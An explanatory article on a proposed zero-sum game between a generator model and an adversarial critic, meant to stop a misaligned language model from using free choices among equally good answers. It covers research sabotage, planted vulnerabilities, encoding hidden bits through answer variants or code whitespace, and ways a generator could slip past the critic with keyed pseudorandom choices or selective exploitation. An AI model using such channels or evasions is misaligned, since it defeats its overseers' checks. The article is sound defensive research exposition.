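# Zero-sum games between a generator and an adversarial critic in language-model training

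## Tasks with many acceptable answers, and how a model could misuse the choice

On many tasks, a large number of different answers earn about the same score, so a language model with a hidden aim could choose among them to serve that aim while still scoring well. *Unexploitable search* (Hilton, Pfau and Irving, 2025) proposed a zero-sum training game as a remedy. The model being trained, called the generator, produces answers, and an adversarial critic picks a property that the generator's answer may fail to have. At equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing only its own strategy, the generator should spread its choices so that they favour no hidden aim.

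### Why a reward leaves choices open

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and draws one according to those probabilities, so the same request can produce different answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a request, a scoring procedure gives each answer a number (the reward), and the training algorithm adjusts the network's weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. For code, the scoring procedure can run the program against tests. For open-ended questions, developers use a reward model, a second network trained to predict human judgements, according to *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning*, a call for research from the UK government's AI Security Institute. The score that training can measure, by either method, is the visible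 reward.

Suppose a user asks for a function that removes duplicate records from a list. The program could sort the list first or keep a table of the records it has seen. It could use a library or not, and its variables could have any names. Every version that passes the tests earns the same reward, so training gives the model no reason to prefer one. Twenty independent two-way choices give 2²⁰ versions, just over a million. Research advice is even less constrained, since a scientist who asks which experiment to run next could reasonably accept any of a dozen proposals. In its May 2025 research agenda, the alignment team at UK AISI wrote that it expects the number of valid solutions to an open-ended task to grow exponentially with the length of the input. The model's free choices are the differences between answers that earn about the same visible reward. Hilton, Pfau and Irving call them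 "free parameters", which are unrelated to the network's weights.

### The exploitable search problem

When a task has many acceptable answers, a model with no hidden aim would choose among them by habit or chance. A misaligned model, meaning one whose goals differ from those its developers intended, could choose among them to serve its own goals. *Unexploitable search* gives the example of research sabotage, in which researchers ask a model which experiments to prioritize. The model gives sound advice each time but systematically fails to mention things the researchers have overlooked. The same freedom would let a model that writes software prepare openings for a later attack, or leave coded messages in its output for later use. Hilton and colleagues call this the exploitable search problem. On such tasks, a misaligned model can pursue an objective across many queries without ever giving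 an answer that scores badly.

In the discussion below the post, one reader objected to the example, arguing that silence about an oversight is sandbagging, which means deliberate underperformance on a reward that training can measure. The reader argued that a human comparing two pieces of advice will prefer the one that points out the overlooked problem, provided the problem is recognisable once somebody has named it. Silence therefore lowers the reward, and ordinary training discourages it. The reader thought the central case was an answer that does well on everything people can check but also slips in a security vulnerability or tilts an experiment towards the wrong conclusion. Another participant replied that research sabotage differs from ordinary sandbagging when the harmful option is easy for the model to find but very hard for anyone to explain to a human, or when the harm lies in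 a plan spread over so many steps that no checker can take in all of them. The objection seems right about the example as worded, but the problem remains wherever the harmful and harmless answers score the same.

### Why the problem belongs to low-stakes settings

Hilton, Pfau and Irving pose the problem for settings in which no single failure is catastrophic. The notion comes from Christiano's *Low stakes alignment* (2021), which calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions. They care instead about average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. If the system starts to behave badly, its developers retrain it before anything irreversible happens.

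In Christiano's formal version, a system makes T decisions in a row. Let ρ be the largest loss any one decision can cause, and let k be the number of decisions before retraining catches up. The goal is a total result within O(ρk√T) of what an aligned system would have achieved. If the constant factor hidden by O(·) is 1, ρ = 1 and k = 10, a system that meets this goal falls short by at most 1,000 after 10,000 decisions (0.1 per decision) and at most 10,000 after a million (0.01 per decision). Because this limit on the average loss per decision shrinks over time, developers can focus on average performance and need not foresee every rare disaster.

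All this assumes that the training objective measures the harm in each decision. If the visible reward scores a harmful variant as high as a harmless one, that assumption fails, and retraining does not help because the training signal contains no error to correct. Christiano wrote that low-stakes settings can still be dangerous, because even in a world where every big change is slow and difficult, the situation could deteriorate "in a thousand tiny pieces each of which humans cannot understand".

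Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, ran into this gap while outlining the argument an AI company might make for using a research agent in-house. The agent works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours, does what would take a person one or two weeks, and sends back something like a research paper, after which the developers reset the data centre. The company trains the agent through debate, in which two models argue over an answer and a judge's verdict sets the reward. Debate is meant to expose false claims, but Buhl and colleagues concede in a footnote that it might miss true but misleading claims and poor framings. They say they are working on "unexploitable search" for errors that are harmless individually but harmful together. Resetting the data centre makes it harder for separate runs to work together, but copies of one model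 can favour the same choices without communicating, and Buhl and colleagues add that runs might still coordinate because the same underlying system produces all of them.

The concern remains in high-stakes settings, but Hilton, Pfau and Irving think any guarantee strong enough to rule out every vulnerability there would probably rule out this misuse too.

### Two formal versions

Let X be the set of possible inputs and Y the set of possible answers. The visible reward R(x, y) gives a number between 0 and 1 to answer y on input x. Inputs arrive according to some probability distribution μ, and a model A that answers x with A(x) earns the average reward E[R(x, A(x))], taken over that distribution. No efficient procedure will find the best possible answer to every input, so the yardstick is a model A* whose average reward is near the best that is achievable in practice. A model performs acceptably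 if

E[R(x, A(x))] ≥ E[R(x, A*(x))] − ε,

where ε is the slack, the amount of visible reward that a model may give up and still count as near-optimal. Slack widens the room for misuse. If flawed answers score 0.1 below sound ones and ε is 0.01, a model can give a flawed answer to one request in ten and still meet the condition.

Hilton and colleagues then suppose that the model has one of two goals:

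1. It wants to maximise a second, secret reward S(x, y).
2. It wants to use its choice of answer as an information channel for extra bits z that have nothing to do with the input.

Shannon capacity, the largest number of bits a receiver can reliably recover per use of a channel, measures the second goal. The design question is whether a game exists whose approximate equilibria block one of these goals while keeping the average visible reward within ε of A*'s.

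Suppose a request has eight equally good answers, one of which relies on a software package with a known weakness, and S is 1 for that variant and 0 for the rest. A model that picks at random gives the weak variant about 125 times in 1,000 requests. A model that pursues S gives it all 1,000 times, with the same visible reward. A model with the second goal, sending hidden information, could number the variants from 0 to 7 in binary, so that each answer carries 3 bits. To send 101, it gives variant five. Over 1,000 answers it sends 3,000 bits, or 375 bytes, which is enough for a short paragraph of plain text. Anyone who knows the numbering can read it, including another copy of the model. Longer answers can hold far more. Hilton, Pfau and Irving remark that a model could hide information across hundreds of lines of code by varying blank space, comments and variable names.

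A harmless version of the second goal already exists. Scott Aaronson designed a watermark for OpenAI that replaces some of the randomness in a model's choice of words with the output of a keyed function. He explains in *Theory and AI Alignment* that the scheme leaves the model's probabilities for each token unchanged, so the quality of the text does not suffer, and whoever holds the key can later identify the text with more than 99.9% confidence. He adds that the scheme cannot embed a signal where good answers don't vary, a limit that applies equally to a misaligned model.

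The first goal matters most for safety, because a secret reward can represent any harm. The drawback of this goal is that it refers to S, which nobody outside the model knows. The second goal does not refer to S. Hilton and colleagues regard the first goal as roughly a corollary of the second, because a model that cannot use its choice as a high-capacity channel will struggle to use it to optimise anything else.

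Suppose there are eight equally likely secret rewards, each favouring a different one of the eight variants. A model that always gives its favourite variant reveals its reward, which transmits 3 bits per answer. If it gives its favourite half the time and spreads the rest evenly, the choice carries about 0.6 bits. If it gives its favourite a quarter of the time, which is twice the rate of chance, the choice carries about 0.08 bits. A training method that limited the choice to 0.08 bits per answer would stop the model from giving its favourite more than about a quarter of the time, on average over the eight rewards.

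Low capacity does not guarantee protection against a secret reward. Even 0.08 bits per answer is enough to double the number of weak programs from 125 to 250 in 1,000. A method that forced the model to give one fixed variant every time would cut the capacity to zero, but that variant might be the weak one. Low capacity protects against a secret reward only if the model also spreads its choices across the variants.

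### Games, mixed strategies and equilibrium

Game theory explains when a player should spread its choices over several moves. In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one player wins the other loses. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a win counts +1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. A player who always chooses rock loses every round once the opponent notices and switches to paper. A player who chooses rock or paper at random, each with probability ½, still loses an average of ½ a point per round to an opponent who always plays paper, since paper beats rock and ties with paper. A player who chooses each of the three moves with probability ⅓ averages 0 against any strategy.

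A mixed strategy chooses among moves with set probabilities. The maximin value is the best result a player can guarantee against a worst-case opponent. In rock-paper-scissors it is 0, and playing each move with probability ⅓ achieves it. When both players do this, neither can gain by changing strategy alone, so the pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium. A player who knew that the opponent favoured rock would do better with paper, but the uniform mixture is useful when the player knows nothing about the opponent. A developer who does not know what a model's side objective might be is in the same position.

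*Domain-Independent Game Abstraction using Word Embedding Techniques* (2026) defines exploitability as the average of the most each player could gain by switching to the best reply to the other's strategy. It is zero at a Nash equilibrium and positive otherwise. In rock-paper-scissors, if one player mixes rock and paper equally while the other plays all three moves equally, the second player could gain ½ and the first nothing, so the exploitability is ¼.

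Language models sample their tokens at random, but *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) found that they struggle to randomize between options with the right probabilities. Foster told six models to choose one letter with a stated probability and another letter the rest of the time, and none did so reliably without a tool that supplies random numbers. Foster also had them play matching pennies, in which one player wins by matching the other's choice. In a version where equilibrium play is an even split, each of the three commercial models, playing the matcher, chose whichever option came first in the prompt in at least 348 of 360 replies. The random-number tool brought the models close to the stated probabilities, but most remained exploitable in the game because they chose the wrong probabilities. Foster did not train the models to randomize, so the results are little evidence of what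 long training against an opponent could achieve, but they do suggest that a generator will not start training with an unexploitable mixture.

### Where the proposal came from

The alignment team's agenda of 7 May 2025 listed unexploitable search among its open problems, both for theorists to formalise and as something to test. The full proposal followed on 21 May, in a post by Benjamin Hilton, Jacob Pfau and Geoffrey Irving, although UK AISI's later call for research credits the problem to Pfau and Irving alone. They credit the idea of controlling entropy (how spread out a probability distribution is) through a game to David Dalrymple, known as davidad. *Alignment with Awakening*, a podcast interview from The Cognitive Revolution, introduces him as until recently the director of Safeguarded AI, a programme at the British research funder ARIA.

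In August 2025 UK AISI invited outside researchers to propose methods that force a model to "randomize performance over all adversarial side-objectives the model can access", and left the exact meaning of that phrase to whoever proposes a method. It also listed questions on which it knew of no earlier work, including how to set up a contest in which one team plants a side objective and another tries to remove it, and whether existing ways of encouraging varied output would be enough without a new game. Pfau and Irving had said in May that they would soon publish an evaluation protocol and datasets. Nobody appears to have published an experiment on the game itself, so the case for it rests on theory and on results from related methods.

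Irving and Pfau have since become founding members of Resolution, an alignment research nonprofit that brings together people from UK AISI and the research group Timaeus. One of its themes is "reachable equilibria", the study of which equilibria practical training will reach. Its founders write that a method like debate is useless if its equilibria are safe but training cannot reach them. The same applies to a game between a generator and a critic.

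## The rules of the game and its equilibrium

The game that Pfau and Irving propose takes one input at a time. A round has four steps:

1. The critic reads the input and picks a classifier, a rule that flags some possible answers and accepts the rest. The generator does not see the classifier.
2. The generator writes its answer.
3. If the classifier accepts the answer, the generator wins the round.
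4. If the classifier flags the answer, the critic tries to write an alternative that the classifier accepts and that earns a similar visible reward. The critic wins if it succeeds, and the generator wins if it fails.

*Unexploitable search* calls the generator Alice, the critic Bob, and a flagged answer "evil". The word "evil" is only a label, since the critic has no information about which answers would serve a hidden aim. Its classifier can flag any property, such as long variable names.

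Suppose a user asks for a function that removes duplicate records, and the critic picks a classifier that flags every program that uses a library. If the generator's program doesn't use a library, the generator wins. If it does, the critic writes a version without one and wins if that version also passes the tests.

### What each rule prevents

The critic has to commit to a classifier before it sees the answer. Otherwise it could flag only that answer, offer any other good one and win every round. The generator would lose whatever it wrote, so training could not improve its play. The classifier also has to stay hidden from the generator, which could otherwise give an accepted answer every time and would have no other reason to vary its answers. Because neither player knows the other's move, a round is equivalent to one in which both move at once, which is how Karlin and Peres define a two-person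 zero-sum game in *Game Theory, Alive* (2015).

The last rule stops the critic from winning every round by flagging every possible answer. A critic that does this always loses, because it has no acceptable alternative to write. The same happens to a critic that flags something no good answer can avoid. For example, a program that removes duplicates has to read the whole list, since the last record might be a duplicate. A critic that flags programs for reading the whole list therefore cannot write a working alternative. The critic can win only by flagging a free choice, meaning a property that the generator's answer has and some comparable answer lacks.

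The condition on visible reward stops the critic from offering a worthless alternative. Without it, the critic could flag every program that contains any code and then offer an empty file. But "similar" has to mean "not much lower". If it meant "about equal", the generator could beat a classifier that accepts only one program, a working one, by writing a program that fails every test, because the critic would have no equally bad alternative to offer.

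The generator can also exploit step 3 by submitting an empty file, which a classifier that flags libraries accepts. Training would have to reward the generator for its visible score as well as for winning rounds, and Pfau and Irving do not specify how to combine the two rewards.

### The equilibrium when n answers are equally good

*Unexploitable search* solves the game for a simple case. The visible reward is either 0 or 1, n answers earn 1, and both players have unlimited computing power, so each can find all n answers. The generator wins if its answer is accepted, so the critic does best to accept as few answers as possible. But the critic has to accept at least one good answer to have an alternative to offer. Its best classifiers, which Pfau and Irving call singleton classifiers, therefore accept exactly one good answer and flag everything else.

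Let p₁, …, pₙ be the probabilities with which the generator gives the n answers. If the critic accepts only answer i, the generator wins with probability pᵢ, because the critic can meet any other answer by offering answer i. A critic that knows the generator's probabilities will accept the least likely answer. The generator can therefore guarantee itself a win rate of

min(p₁, …, pₙ).

The probabilities of the n good answers add up to at most 1, so the smallest cannot exceed 1/n, and it equals 1/n only if all n probabilities are equal. So the generator's best strategy is to give each good answer equally often, and the value of the game is 1/n.

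Suppose only four versions of the program pass the tests: A sorts the list with a library, B sorts it without one, C keeps a table with a library, and D keeps a table without one. The table below shows how often a generator wins if the critic is given the generator's probabilities.

| Probabilities of A, B, C, D | Critic's best classifier | Generator's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | accepts any one version | 25% |
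| 70%, 10%, 10%, 10% | accepts only B, only C or only D | 10% |
| 40%, 30%, 20%, 10% | accepts only D | 10% |
| 33⅓%, 33⅓%, 33⅓%, 0% | accepts only D | 0% |
| 100%, 0%, 0%, 0% | accepts only B, only C or only D | 0% |

The generator's win rate depends only on the probability of its least likely version. A generator that gives A 70% of the time scores the same as one that gives it 40% of the time if their least likely versions are equally probable. A generator that never gives one of the versions scores no better than one that always gives A. Even a perfect generator loses three rounds in four, so a low win rate does not mean that training has failed.

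The uniform strategy also works against classifiers that accept more than one version or none. The generator wins 50% of the time against a classifier that accepts two of the four versions, and 100% of the time against one that accepts none.

The critic has to randomise too. If it accepted A in 40% of rounds and the others in 20% each, the generator would always give A and win 40% of the time. If it accepts each version in a quarter of rounds, the generator wins 25% of the time whatever it writes. No strategy does better for the critic. Every classifier it uses must accept at least one good answer, since otherwise the generator wins automatically. The chances that the critic accepts A, B, C and D therefore add up to at least 100%, so at least one version is accepted 25% of the time or more, and the generator can win at least that often by always giving it. The same argument works for any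 n, and Pfau and Irving use a version of it to show that the critic's strategy is unique.

The result depends on reading "singleton classifier" as one that accepts a single answer and flags the rest, though the term could also mean the reverse. Against a uniform generator with four versions, a critic that accepts only one version wins three quarters of rounds, while a critic that flags only one wins a quarter.

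John von Neumann's minimax theorem establishes that in every finite two-person zero-sum game, if the players can randomise, the largest average gain one player can guarantee equals the smallest average loss the other can ensure. Karlin and Peres illustrate this with a game in which one player hides either one coin in the left hand or two coins in the right, and the other picks a hand and keeps what is there. Without randomising, the hider can limit the loss to one coin, and the chooser can guarantee nothing. If each chooses left two-thirds of the time, the hider loses no more than two-thirds of a coin on average, and the chooser gains at least that much. A player using its optimal probabilities loses nothing by revealing them. Even if the critic samples the generator thousands of times and learns exactly how it mixes its answers, a uniform generator still wins a share 1/n of rounds.

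The argument extends to graded rewards if the rules set a margin within which scores count as "similar". Suppose the critic's alternative may score at most 0.05 less than the generator's answer, and the best possible score is 1. The equilibrium strategy is then uniform over all answers that score at least 0.95. If ten answers score 1 and 90 score 0.95, the generator's average falls from 1 to 0.955. The game can lower visible reward by at most the margin, so a developer who allows a slack of ε should set the margin no higher than ε.

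### Whether uniform play gives good answers

So far, the argument does not distinguish safe answers from harmful ones. Pfau and Irving's first target is the weak goal, a probability of ½ that an output is bad. To reach it, they add a symmetric solutions assumption, under which every bad answer has a good one close by that scores about as well. Their example is a bad output that is a good output with one or more subtle flaws, which could be removed without losing much reward. They conclude that at least half of the generator's answers are good at the uniform equilibrium.

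The conclusion does not follow from the assumption. Suppose a clean program passes the tests, as do three flawed variants, each with a different weakness added. The assumption holds because the clean program is near each flawed one. All four programs earn the same visible reward, so the uniform generator produces each of them 25% of the time, and 75% of its answers are flawed.

The assumption allows many bad answers to share one good neighbour, but the conclusion requires a different good answer for each bad one. If up to d bad answers share a neighbour, uniform play guarantees only that at least a fraction 1/(1 + d) of answers is good, which is a half when d is 1 and a quarter when d is 3.

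Removable flaws can make the share of clean programs much smaller. Suppose a program has ten places where the generator could add a weakness, and each place has one clean version and one flawed version. Only one of the 1,024 combinations is clean, so uniform play produces a clean program about 0.1% of the time. If each place instead has 99 clean versions and one flawed one, about 90% of the combinations are clean. The result depends on the number of clean versions at each place, which the symmetric solutions assumption does not specify.

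Pfau and Irving seem to expect something closer to the second case. In the comments on their post, a reader worried that the game would encourage evil answers about half the time. One of the two replied that sampling answers in proportion to their reward should, in the ideal case, give good answers almost always, and suggested that the symmetric solutions assumption had obscured this. That may well be true of ordinary code, where most ways of writing a working function are harmless. It is less clear for tasks with few safe answers, such as configuring a firewall when many loose settings pass the same tests. On such a task the game could make a well-behaved generator worse. In the example with three flawed variants, a generator that always gave the clean program would lose every round to a critic that accepted only a flawed one, and training would push its rate of bad answers from 0% towards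 75%.

The calculation does not depend on "near", because players with unlimited computing power can find a good answer anywhere. Pfau and Irving expect nearness to matter once the players' computing power is limited, and say the word would then need a formal definition. A limited critic could plausibly find a clean program by editing a flawed one, even if it could not have written one from scratch.

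### Why the choice must be random on each input

The critic picks a new classifier for each input, so the generator has to randomize its answer to each input separately. Suppose a generator counts the letters in the request, divides by four and uses the remainder to choose version A, B, C or D of its answer. Over many requests it gives each version about 25% of the time, but a critic that knows the rule can predict every answer, accept a different version and win every round.

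A balanced average can also hide harm. Suppose version D contains a security weakness, and 250 out of 1,000 requests come from banks. A generator could give D to every bank and divide A, B and C evenly among the other customers. D would make up 25% of all answers, the same as under uniform play, but all 250 banks would receive the insecure version. A generator that chose uniformly on every input would give D to about 63 of them.

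The critic's input has to include everything the generator reads. Suppose the generator's instructions contain a secret random number from 0 to 3, and the generator uses it to choose which version of the answer to give. Its choices will look uniform to a critic that sees only the user's request, but each answer will still carry two bits to anybody who knows the code. A critic that also sees the secret number can predict the answer and penalize it.

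The habit of taking the first option, which Foster found in matching pennies, can produce a balanced average without any randomness. The open-weight model Gemma 4, playing the matcher in the even-split version, took the first option in all 1,440 of its replies. Because Foster had listed each option first in half of the prompts, Gemma 4 chose each option exactly 50% of the time. Foster then raised one of the prizes and read 16 of Gemma 4's replies. In each one, Gemma 4 worked out the equilibrium probabilities but then argued for a single option.

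Most models that could see their earlier choices were also predictable, because they switched options too often. Foster asked six models for ten choices in a row at even odds and showed each model its own record. Five of them chose the named option between 49% and 55% of the time, but switched options in 80% to 99% of consecutive choices. All 48 of Gemma 4's sequences contained exactly five of each option, a split that fair coin flips would produce in about a quarter of sequences. An opponent that saw the record could predict most of the next choices.

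In *Repeated Matching Pennies with Limited Randomness*, Budinich and Fortnow (2011) prove that each round of a repeated game needs fresh randomness. If a player has fewer than 500 random bits for 1,000 rounds, an opponent with unlimited computing power can win an average of at least half a point per round, which means winning at least three rounds in four. The opponent lists every sequence of moves that the player's random bits could produce, removes those that don't match the moves so far, and bets on the most common next move among the rest.

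### What the proof leaves out

The proof describes an exact equilibrium, but training could at best approximate one. Budinich and Fortnow use the usual definition of an approximate equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain more than a small tolerance by changing alone. In this game, that condition hardly constrains the generator when there are many good answers. For the program with 20 independent two-way choices and just over a million acceptable versions, suppose the critic mixes uniformly over the singleton classifiers and the generator always gives the same version. The generator wins about one round in a million, and no other strategy would win more. The critic could gain only about one more round in a million by accepting some other version instead. A completely predictable generator can therefore be part of an approximate equilibrium with a tolerance of a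 millionth.

Games with larger values have a milder version of the same problem. Lipton and Young, in *Simple Strategies for Large Zero-Sum Games with Applications to Complexity Theory*, prove that a player can get within a tolerance t of the value by choosing evenly among about ln(c)/(2t²) moves, where c is the number of moves open to the opponent and payoffs run from 0 to 1. If the critic has a million classifiers and the tolerance is 0.1, then 691 answers are enough, and the generator can leave out the rest, however many good answers exist. To prove this, they draw that many answers at random from an optimal mixture and show that at least one such draw does nearly as well as the full mixture against every classifier.

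A tolerance measured as a fraction of the value would be much stricter. If the generator must win at least 90% of the value 1/n against every singleton classifier, it must give each good-scoring answer a probability of at least 0.9/n. When half of those answers are harmful, the harmless half receives at least 45% of the probability and the harmful half at most 55%. The generator must also mix many more answers. *On the Number of Iterations for Dantzig-Wolfe Optimization and Packing-Covering Approximation Algorithms* shows that for some games the number of moves needed for this kind of accuracy grows in proportion to one over the value. When the value is 1/n, the generator needs about n answers.

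Limited computing power changes the equilibrium. Suppose the critic can find only three of the eight good answers to a request. It can mix evenly over classifiers that each accept one of those three, and any other answer will lose. The generator's best reply is to give each of the three a third of the time, so it never gives the other five. If all three are flawed, every answer the generator gives will be flawed too.

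The game does not constrain a generator that is stronger than its critic. If the generator can write answers that score 0.9 while the critic's best attempts score 0.6, the critic can never produce a comparable alternative. The generator then wins every round and can choose among its 0.9 answers however it likes. This limit is serious because developers worry most about misuse by a model more capable than its overseers.

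Budinich and Fortnow also study players limited to efficient algorithms, whose running time grows no faster than a power of the number of rounds. These players can reach an approximate equilibrium with far fewer random bits than rounds, but only if one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. Most cryptographers believe they do. If so, a player can stretch a short random key into a long sequence that no efficient opponent can tell from coin flips. A generator that chose its answers this way would look random to any practical critic that never saw two answers to the same input, but anyone with the key could predict every choice. Aaronson's watermark works on the same principle. If the generator's choice depended only on the key and the input, a critic that could sample it repeatedly on one input would catch it, because the answer would be the same every time.

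Pfau and Irving write that they do not know whether the game works well with limited computation and data. As a starting point for theory, they suggest restricting the critic to classifiers below a certain circuit complexity, a measure of how many elementary operations a classifier needs. They also propose restricting it to a small set of classifiers, partly to avoid the problem of enormous n.

A developer can only estimate the generator's behaviour from limited data. If an input has four good answers, around a hundred rounds on it would usually distinguish a generator that wins 25% of the time from one that wins 10%. If it has a million good answers, even a million rounds would yield only about one win for a uniform generator and none for a generator that always gave the same answer. Training would play far fewer rounds than that on each input, so the generator would have to learn to randomise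 on some inputs and generalise to others.

The generator might not randomise on every input, and the exceptions might not be random. UK AISI's alignment team points out that standard learning theory guarantees success on all but a small fraction of cases and treats the failures as random draws from the underlying data, whereas a sufficiently advanced model could control which cases fail. Suppose a generator randomised perfectly on 99% of inputs and pursued its own aim on the other 1%. Its average win rate would fall by at most 1% of 1/n, far too little to measure, but it could still choose which 10,000 of a million requests to exploit.

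## Why randomising protects against an unknown objective

The idea that a player should randomise when an opponent sets the objective predates Pfau and Irving's game. One source is reinforcement learning, where a popular family of methods rewards an agent for being unpredictable as well as for succeeding. Researchers have since proved that adding this bonus amounts to playing against an opponent who alters the task reward. The proofs also show which alterations the agent can withstand. These do not include a harm that attaches to one answer and leaves the rewards for all others unchanged.

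### Reward plus entropy

An agent's policy is the rule that gives each available action a probability. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest average reward, and always taking the best action achieves that. If several actions tie for best, every way of dividing the probability among them does equally well, and a misaligned model could use that freedom. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning breaks the tie by adding entropy to the reward. For a single decision, it maximises

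E[r(a)] + α·H(π), where H(π) = −Σ π(a) ln π(a).

Here r(a) is the reward for action a, π(a) is the probability of taking it, and α is the reward per unit of entropy. The best policy gives each action a probability proportional to exp(r(a)/α). With rewards of 2 and 1, the better action gets 73% when α = 1 and more than 99.99% when α = 0.1. Actions with equal rewards get equal probabilities at any α above zero, so if four programs all pass the tests, the best policy gives each one 25%, as in the game with the critic.

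### An opponent who sets the reward

Eysenbach and Levine (2019), in *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?*, derived the entropy term from a zero-sum game. A policy player fixes its probabilities, and a reward player then picks whichever allowed reward function gives that policy the lowest average. Every allowed function has the form

r′(a) = r(a) − ln q(a),

where q is any probability distribution over the actions. The term −ln q(a) is a bonus, small where q is high and large where q is low. To keep the total down, the reward player sets q high on the actions that the policy takes most often. Its best choice is to copy the policy exactly, and the average bonus then equals the policy's entropy. The worst-case average reward is therefore the reward plus the entropy, with α = 1. Eysenbach and Levine built on a 2004 result by Peter Grünwald and Philip Dawid, who had linked maximum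 entropy to worst-case prediction.

The reward player resembles the critic, since both gain by predicting the generator. They differ in how heavily they penalise a given imbalance, as the four-program example shows.

| Probabilities of the four programs | Generator's win rate against the best critic | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 25% | 1.39 |
| 40%, 30%, 20%, 10% | 10% | 1.28 |
| 33⅓%, 33⅓%, 33⅓%, 0% | 0% | 1.10 |
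| 70%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 10% | 0.94 |
| 100%, 0%, 0%, 0% | 0% | 0 |

Entropy rises smoothly as the choices spread out, so training can improve it at every stage. But it falls only a little when the generator leaves out a program. A generator that never gives one of four programs, perhaps the only clean one, can still have an entropy of 1.10 out of a possible 1.39. With a thousand equally good programs, leaving one out would lower entropy by only about 0.001. In both cases, the critic's best reply wins every round.

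Eysenbach and Levine checked the equivalence on ten small problems, each with five actions whose average rewards they drew at random. Maximum-entropy learning converged to the best worst-case reward. Fictitious play, an older method in which each player repeatedly makes its best reply to the opponent's average past play, failed unless they gave it the reward of every action, including those it had not taken. So even with five actions, training the two players against each other was harder than adding a fixed entropy bonus.

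### A target nobody can see

The same paper contains a second argument for randomising that involves no opponent. An agent has to hit a target, knows only how likely each target is, and keeps trying until it succeeds. Eysenbach and Levine's example is a doctor who treats a patient without knowing the illness, where the patient returns until some treatment works. If the policy picks option i with probability π(i), it needs 1/π(i) attempts on average when i is the target. With p(i) as the agent's belief that i is the target, the regret is

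Σ p(i)/π(i).

(Counting only the failures would lower this by one for every policy, so the best policy stays the same.) The minimum occurs when π(i) is proportional to the square root of p(i).

Suppose four options have beliefs 0.64, 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04. The square roots are 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, which add up to 1.8. Dividing each root by 1.8 gives the best probabilities, about 44%, 22%, 22% and 11%. The regret is 1.8², or 3.24.

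| Policy | Average attempts, given the beliefs | Average attempts if the worst option is the target |
|---|---|---|
| Always the likeliest option | infinite | infinite |
| Match the beliefs (64%, 16%, 16%, 4%) | 4 | 25 |
| Square root of the beliefs (44%, 22%, 22%, 11%) | 3.24 | 9 |
| Uniform (25% each) | 4 | 4 |

Choosing each option as often as one believes it to be correct, as people and many animals tend to do in experiments, does no better here than ignoring the beliefs. The last column shows how many attempts the agent needs on average if an adversary places the target after seeing the policy. This number is 1/min π(i), the reciprocal of the generator's win rate against the best critic. Uniform play is best against such an adversary, but a player with trustworthy beliefs should favour the likelier options.

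Randomising works better here only because the policy is the same at every attempt. An agent that remembered its failures would try the options in order of likelihood and need 0.64 × 1 + 0.16 × 2 + 0.16 × 3 + 0.04 × 4 = 1.6 attempts on average. The argument applies to a model whose copies answer separate requests without a shared record, and it is much weaker for a single agent that records its attempts.

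Maximum-entropy learning solves the target problem if the reward for option i is ½ ln p(i), where p(i) is the probability that i is the target. Any set of rewards therefore implies a belief about the target, with p(i) proportional to exp(2r(i)). With two options, rewards of 2 and 1 imply probabilities of 88% and 12%. Equal rewards imply equal probabilities, so a developer who adds an entropy term and rewards all passing answers equally is acting as if each were equally likely to be the one that matters.

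### What the later proofs assume

Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, proved two theorems, one about altered rewards and one about altered environments. The reward theorem assumes that rewards are finite and that the policy gives every action some probability in every situation. The adversary sees the policy and can then lower rewards within a budget. The budget applies on average over the situations the policy reaches, so the adversary can concentrate its changes where the agent goes most often.

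The environment theorem matters for agents that act over many steps, because what happens after each action may change too. It assumes positive rewards and applies to a policy trained on a "pessimistic" substitute reward, which combines the logarithm of the original reward with a bonus for reaching situations with unpredictable consequences. The theorem gives a lower bound on the worst case, whereas the 2019 result was an equality. Computing the substitute requires knowledge of the environment that a developer may not have. Eysenbach and Levine also warn that the protection appears only with fairly large entropy coefficients, and that their set of altered environments differs from those used in other work on robust control.

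In simulation, a robot arm trained with the entropy term learned several routes for inserting a peg into a hole, while ordinary training taught it one. When an adversary moved the hole by 1.5 or 2 centimetres, only the arm with several routes succeeded, because some of its routes still worked. Both failed at larger shifts. A second experiment, on four standard control tasks with altered rewards, is weaker evidence because its worst-case reward was r(a) − ln π(a), whose average is the quantity that maximum-entropy training already maximises.

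### A KL penalty as an opponent

*Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) shows that in the entropy version, with a finite list of actions, −ln q(a) is never negative, so the opponent can only raise rewards. The agent is therefore robust only to increases in reward. The unaltered reward is not among those the opponent can choose, and a stronger entropy term can appear to make the policy less robust.

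They repaired this by measuring the policy against a reference policy π₀ with the KL divergence, KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(a) ln(π(a)/π₀(a)). Against a uniform reference over n actions, the divergence is ln n minus the entropy, so penalising it produces the same best policy as rewarding entropy. The opponent is different, though. Maximising E[r] − (1/β)·KL(π‖π₀) equals a game in which the adversary subtracts an amount Δ(a) from the reward for each action, and its most damaging choice is

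Δ(a) = (1/β) ln(π(a)/π₀(a)).

Suppose a generator produces four equally good programs with probabilities 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, with a uniform reference and β = 1. The adversary subtracts Δ = ln(0.7/0.25), about 1.03, from the reward for the most likely program. For each of the others, Δ is ln(0.1/0.25), about −0.92, so their rewards rise by 0.92. The generator's average loss is 0.7 × 1.03 − 0.3 × 0.92, or about 0.45, which equals the KL divergence from the reference. If every program originally had a reward of 1, the most likely one now has a reward of −0.03 and the others have 1.92, so the generator would do better by moving probability to the others. When all four are equally likely, every Δ is zero and the generator can't gain by shifting probability.

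When rewards differ, the adversary evens them out. With rewards of 2 and 1, the best policy is again 73% and 27%. The adversary lowers the better action's reward by 0.38 and raises the worse one's by 0.62, so both become 1.62 and the agent has no reason to prefer either. This indifference is typical of a mixed-strategy equilibrium, and a generator facing a well-mixed critic is indifferent in the same way.

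### Which rewards the penalty protects

For KL penalties, Brekelmans and colleagues state the adversary's limits as a single inequality. It may choose any changes that satisfy

Σ π₀(a) exp(β·Δ(a)) ≤ 1.

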